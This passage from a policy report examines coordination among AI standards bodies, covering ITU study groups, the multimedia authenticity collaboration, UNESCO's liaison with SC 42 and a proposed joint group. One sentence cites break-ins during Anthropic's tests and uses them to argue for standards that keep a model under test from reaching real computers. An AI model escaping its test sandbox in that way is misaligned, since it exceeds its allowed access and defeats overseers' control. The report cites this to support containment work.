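ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), the announcement of the Statement, refers to the three organisations' "complementary mandates" but does not explain who is responsible for which AI topics. No public plan appears to assign safety topics to named bodies. The closest is a roadmap that ITU published in 2022, which covers 15 committees and organisations, including SC 42 and IEEE, and has a chapter on gaps. However, it is organised around the bodies that were already writing AI standards, and it predates ISO/IEC 42001.

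Even within ITU, a "lead study group" can only coordinate the other groups that want to work on the same subject. Delegates debated its role in January 2026 and agreed that it coordinates "without authoritative power", according to ITU's *Draft report of the meeting of WP2/TSAG* (2026). The groups' chairs should settle disputes among themselves, and a working party of ITU's advisory group steps in if they can't.

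The meeting already had such a dispute. The study group on security had proposed to lead the work on trust, but the group on the internet of things and smart cities raised concerns. The delegates did not agree on a leader, and Russia suggested asking the member states. If study groups with the same members and secretariat cannot agree on who leads, separate organisations will find it harder.

At the same meeting, delegates adopted AI security as a new area of study. ITU joins SC 27, ETSI and JTC 21 in working on a subject that three documents already cover. The overlap will do little harm if the study group concentrates on telecommunications, where ITU has the most expertise.

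ITU also has a joint coordination activity on AI, which began meeting in 2023 and can run until May 2027 under its present two-year term. The United States asked ITU to stop creating such groups and leave coordination to the lead study groups. This would mean fewer meetings, but the lead groups cannot overrule anyone, and one question in the debate was how organisations outside ITU would take part without the joint activities.

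### The multimedia authenticity collaboration

Several kinds of standard could help viewers recognise a fake video, and different organisations write them. After a workshop in 2024, ITU therefore set up a collaboration on AI and multimedia authenticity under the World Standards Cooperation. ITU's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration* lists its aims as providing a forum, mapping existing standards, finding gaps and supporting government policy. The participants include the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the human rights organisation Witness and C2PA, a coalition that writes a specification for recording where content comes from.

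A technical paper from the World Standards Cooperation (2025) sorts the existing standards into five clusters. Applied to videos of the mayor, they would work roughly like this:

- **Content provenance:** a record of which camera made a genuine recording and who edited it.
- **Trust and authenticity:** ways to check that the record is intact and that its author is who they claim to be.
- **Asset identifiers:** a code that identifies the recording wherever it appears.
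- **Rights declarations:** the owner's terms of use, such as whether developers may train AI on it.
- **Watermarking:** a signal hidden in the picture or sound, which an AI video generator could add to everything it makes.

An annex shows which types of media each standard supports, so a broadcaster that needs to label both sound and video can quickly rule out unsuitable standards.

The map cannot ensure that companies use the standards together. Suppose the mayor's office attaches a provenance record to its real videos, but a messaging app deletes the record when it compresses the file. Meanwhile, the forger uses a generator that adds no watermark. Viewers receive a real video and a fake one, both unlabeled, even if all the standards are sound. To prevent this, someone would have to get camera makers, AI developers and messaging companies to agree on what each must preserve.

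The collaboration has also produced a paper with guidance for policymakers, and it reported on its year's work to ITU's advisory group in January 2026. It does not appear to have produced a joint standard or assigned any gap to a named body. This roughly matches its founders' intent, since the terms of reference published by ITU describe a group that works by consensus and maps the field. The joint group on functional safety, by contrast, is expected to complete a text.

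This is still the best example of the coordination procedure in practice. ITU proposed a field of work, the Coordination Group found related work in ISO and IEC, and the organisations made an inventory together before writing anything new. With a similar inventory for AI security, they might have found the different definitions of data poisoning while they were still easy to change.

### UNESCO's links to the technical bodies

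UNESCO's only clear formal link to the drafting of AI standards is its liaison with SC 42. Impact assessment is a good test of how much the liaison achieves, because both bodies were working on the subject at the same time.

In April 2022 SC 42 agreed to hold a vote on starting the project that became ISO/IEC 42005. UNESCO became a liaison that autumn, so the two organisations had a formal link for about two and a half years while SC 42 wrote the standard. Public bodies still got two separate formats. UNESCO may have sent comments that improved the standard, but the committee's working papers are not public.

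UNESCO and ITU also run a working group on AI for UN agencies (ITU, 2026). ISO and IEC are not UN agencies, so the group provides no direct link to SC 42.

Suppose a UNESCO readiness assessment finds that people in one country cannot appeal when software stops their benefits. This finding would affect ISO/IEC 42005 only if UNESCO submitted a comment or sent an expert, or if the country's standards body raised the matter when SC 42 revised the document. No fixed procedure ensures that either happens, and the standards bodies of many countries UNESCO has worked with may have few AI experts to spare.

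The OECD got its incident framework into SC 42 by presenting a finished text and asking for a project. UNESCO could try the same with its scales for the severity of harm, which are closer to a technical specification than anything in the Recommendation. SC 42 would probably want clearer boundaries between the grades, which would also improve UNESCO's questionnaire.

### ITU's idea for a joint group

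ITU's 2025 governance report suggested modelling the proposed joint group with ISO and IEC on ITU's own focus groups. ITU had already run such groups with other UN agencies on health and disaster management. The joint group would work on a reference architecture, a risk taxonomy and sandbox tests, while IEEE would write more guidance on building ethics into design.

The taxonomy is the most useful part of this proposal. If everyone classified attacks and harms the same way, a company could reuse one risk register for several standards. But ETSI, CEN and CENELEC are not part of the proposed group, so their conflicting definitions of data poisoning could remain. UNESCO has no role either, although listing risks involves ethical judgements about which harms to include.

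The test framework is harder to justify because the ISO/IEC 42119 series is already under way, and a new group could easily produce another general method. The group would add more if it dealt only with the sandbox, for instance with how to stop a model under test from reaching real computers. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests show the need for such work.

ITU said the idea "could involve" a joint group but gave no date and named no committee. In July 2026 it started a focus group on agents that follows the same model, but as its own group rather than a joint one.

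### One coordinator or several competitors

At the launch of the database, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that the number of standards often confuses governments and companies. He wanted the bodies to meet regularly to discuss how their standards work in practice and to reduce overlap. The number of bodies involved supports his case. There are nine parties, counting the seven contributors to the database, UNESCO, and CEN-CENELEC as one. They would need 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 separate links if each kept in touch with every other, but only nine if they all worked through a central coordinator.

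A coordinator could also ask a particular body to take on a subject that all of them avoid, and publish its reply if it refused. For example, each body can reasonably leave tests for dangerous capabilities to someone better qualified, with the result that nobody writes the standard.

Onoe replied on the same panel that no single organisation can cover every area of technology. This is a good argument against having one organisation write all the standards, but an organisation could coordinate them without writing any.

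A better argument for competition is that committees can fail. Suppose two bodies work independently on limits for agents, and each has a 60 per cent chance of finishing a useful standard within three years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84 per cent. A coordinator who allowed only one to try would reduce that chance by 24 percentage points. Competition also creates a 36 per cent chance that both succeed and developers have to deal with two standards, but that seems acceptable for an urgent safety problem.

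A single office that could block projects would have a great deal of power, and a government or large company that wanted no standard on a subject would need to win over only that office. IEEE, ETSI and the industry consortia are independent and would have little reason to obey its decisions.

These arguments support competition between methods but not between definitions, since nobody gains from data poisoning having two meanings. A coordinator could maintain common definitions and a public list of subjects that no body has taken on, even without the power to block anything. The existing Coordination Group could do this if it admitted the other organisations and looked at individual projects.

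### The four questions for coordination

The boards of ISO, IEC and ITU have given the Coordination Group a mandate to recommend joint work, but no body has a mandate to assign safety topics across all the organisations.

The notices and the database are in use, and the authenticity collaboration has published its map. ITU's joint group is still only an idea.

The Seoul Statement's four commitments have no targets, so nobody can measure progress on them. Yet Philippe Metzger, the head of IEC, said at the database launch that people would measure the standards bodies by the real effects of their standards. The three organisations could start with something simpler, such as publishing how many AI projects received comments from human rights organisations and what the drafters changed in response.

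The coordination tools overlap as well. The Coordination Group maintains a survey of individual AI standards documents, which it was turning into an interactive map in 2025. In July of that year, ITU, ISO and IEC launched a database that covers much of the same material. Staff have to keep both up to date, although the two do not conflict.
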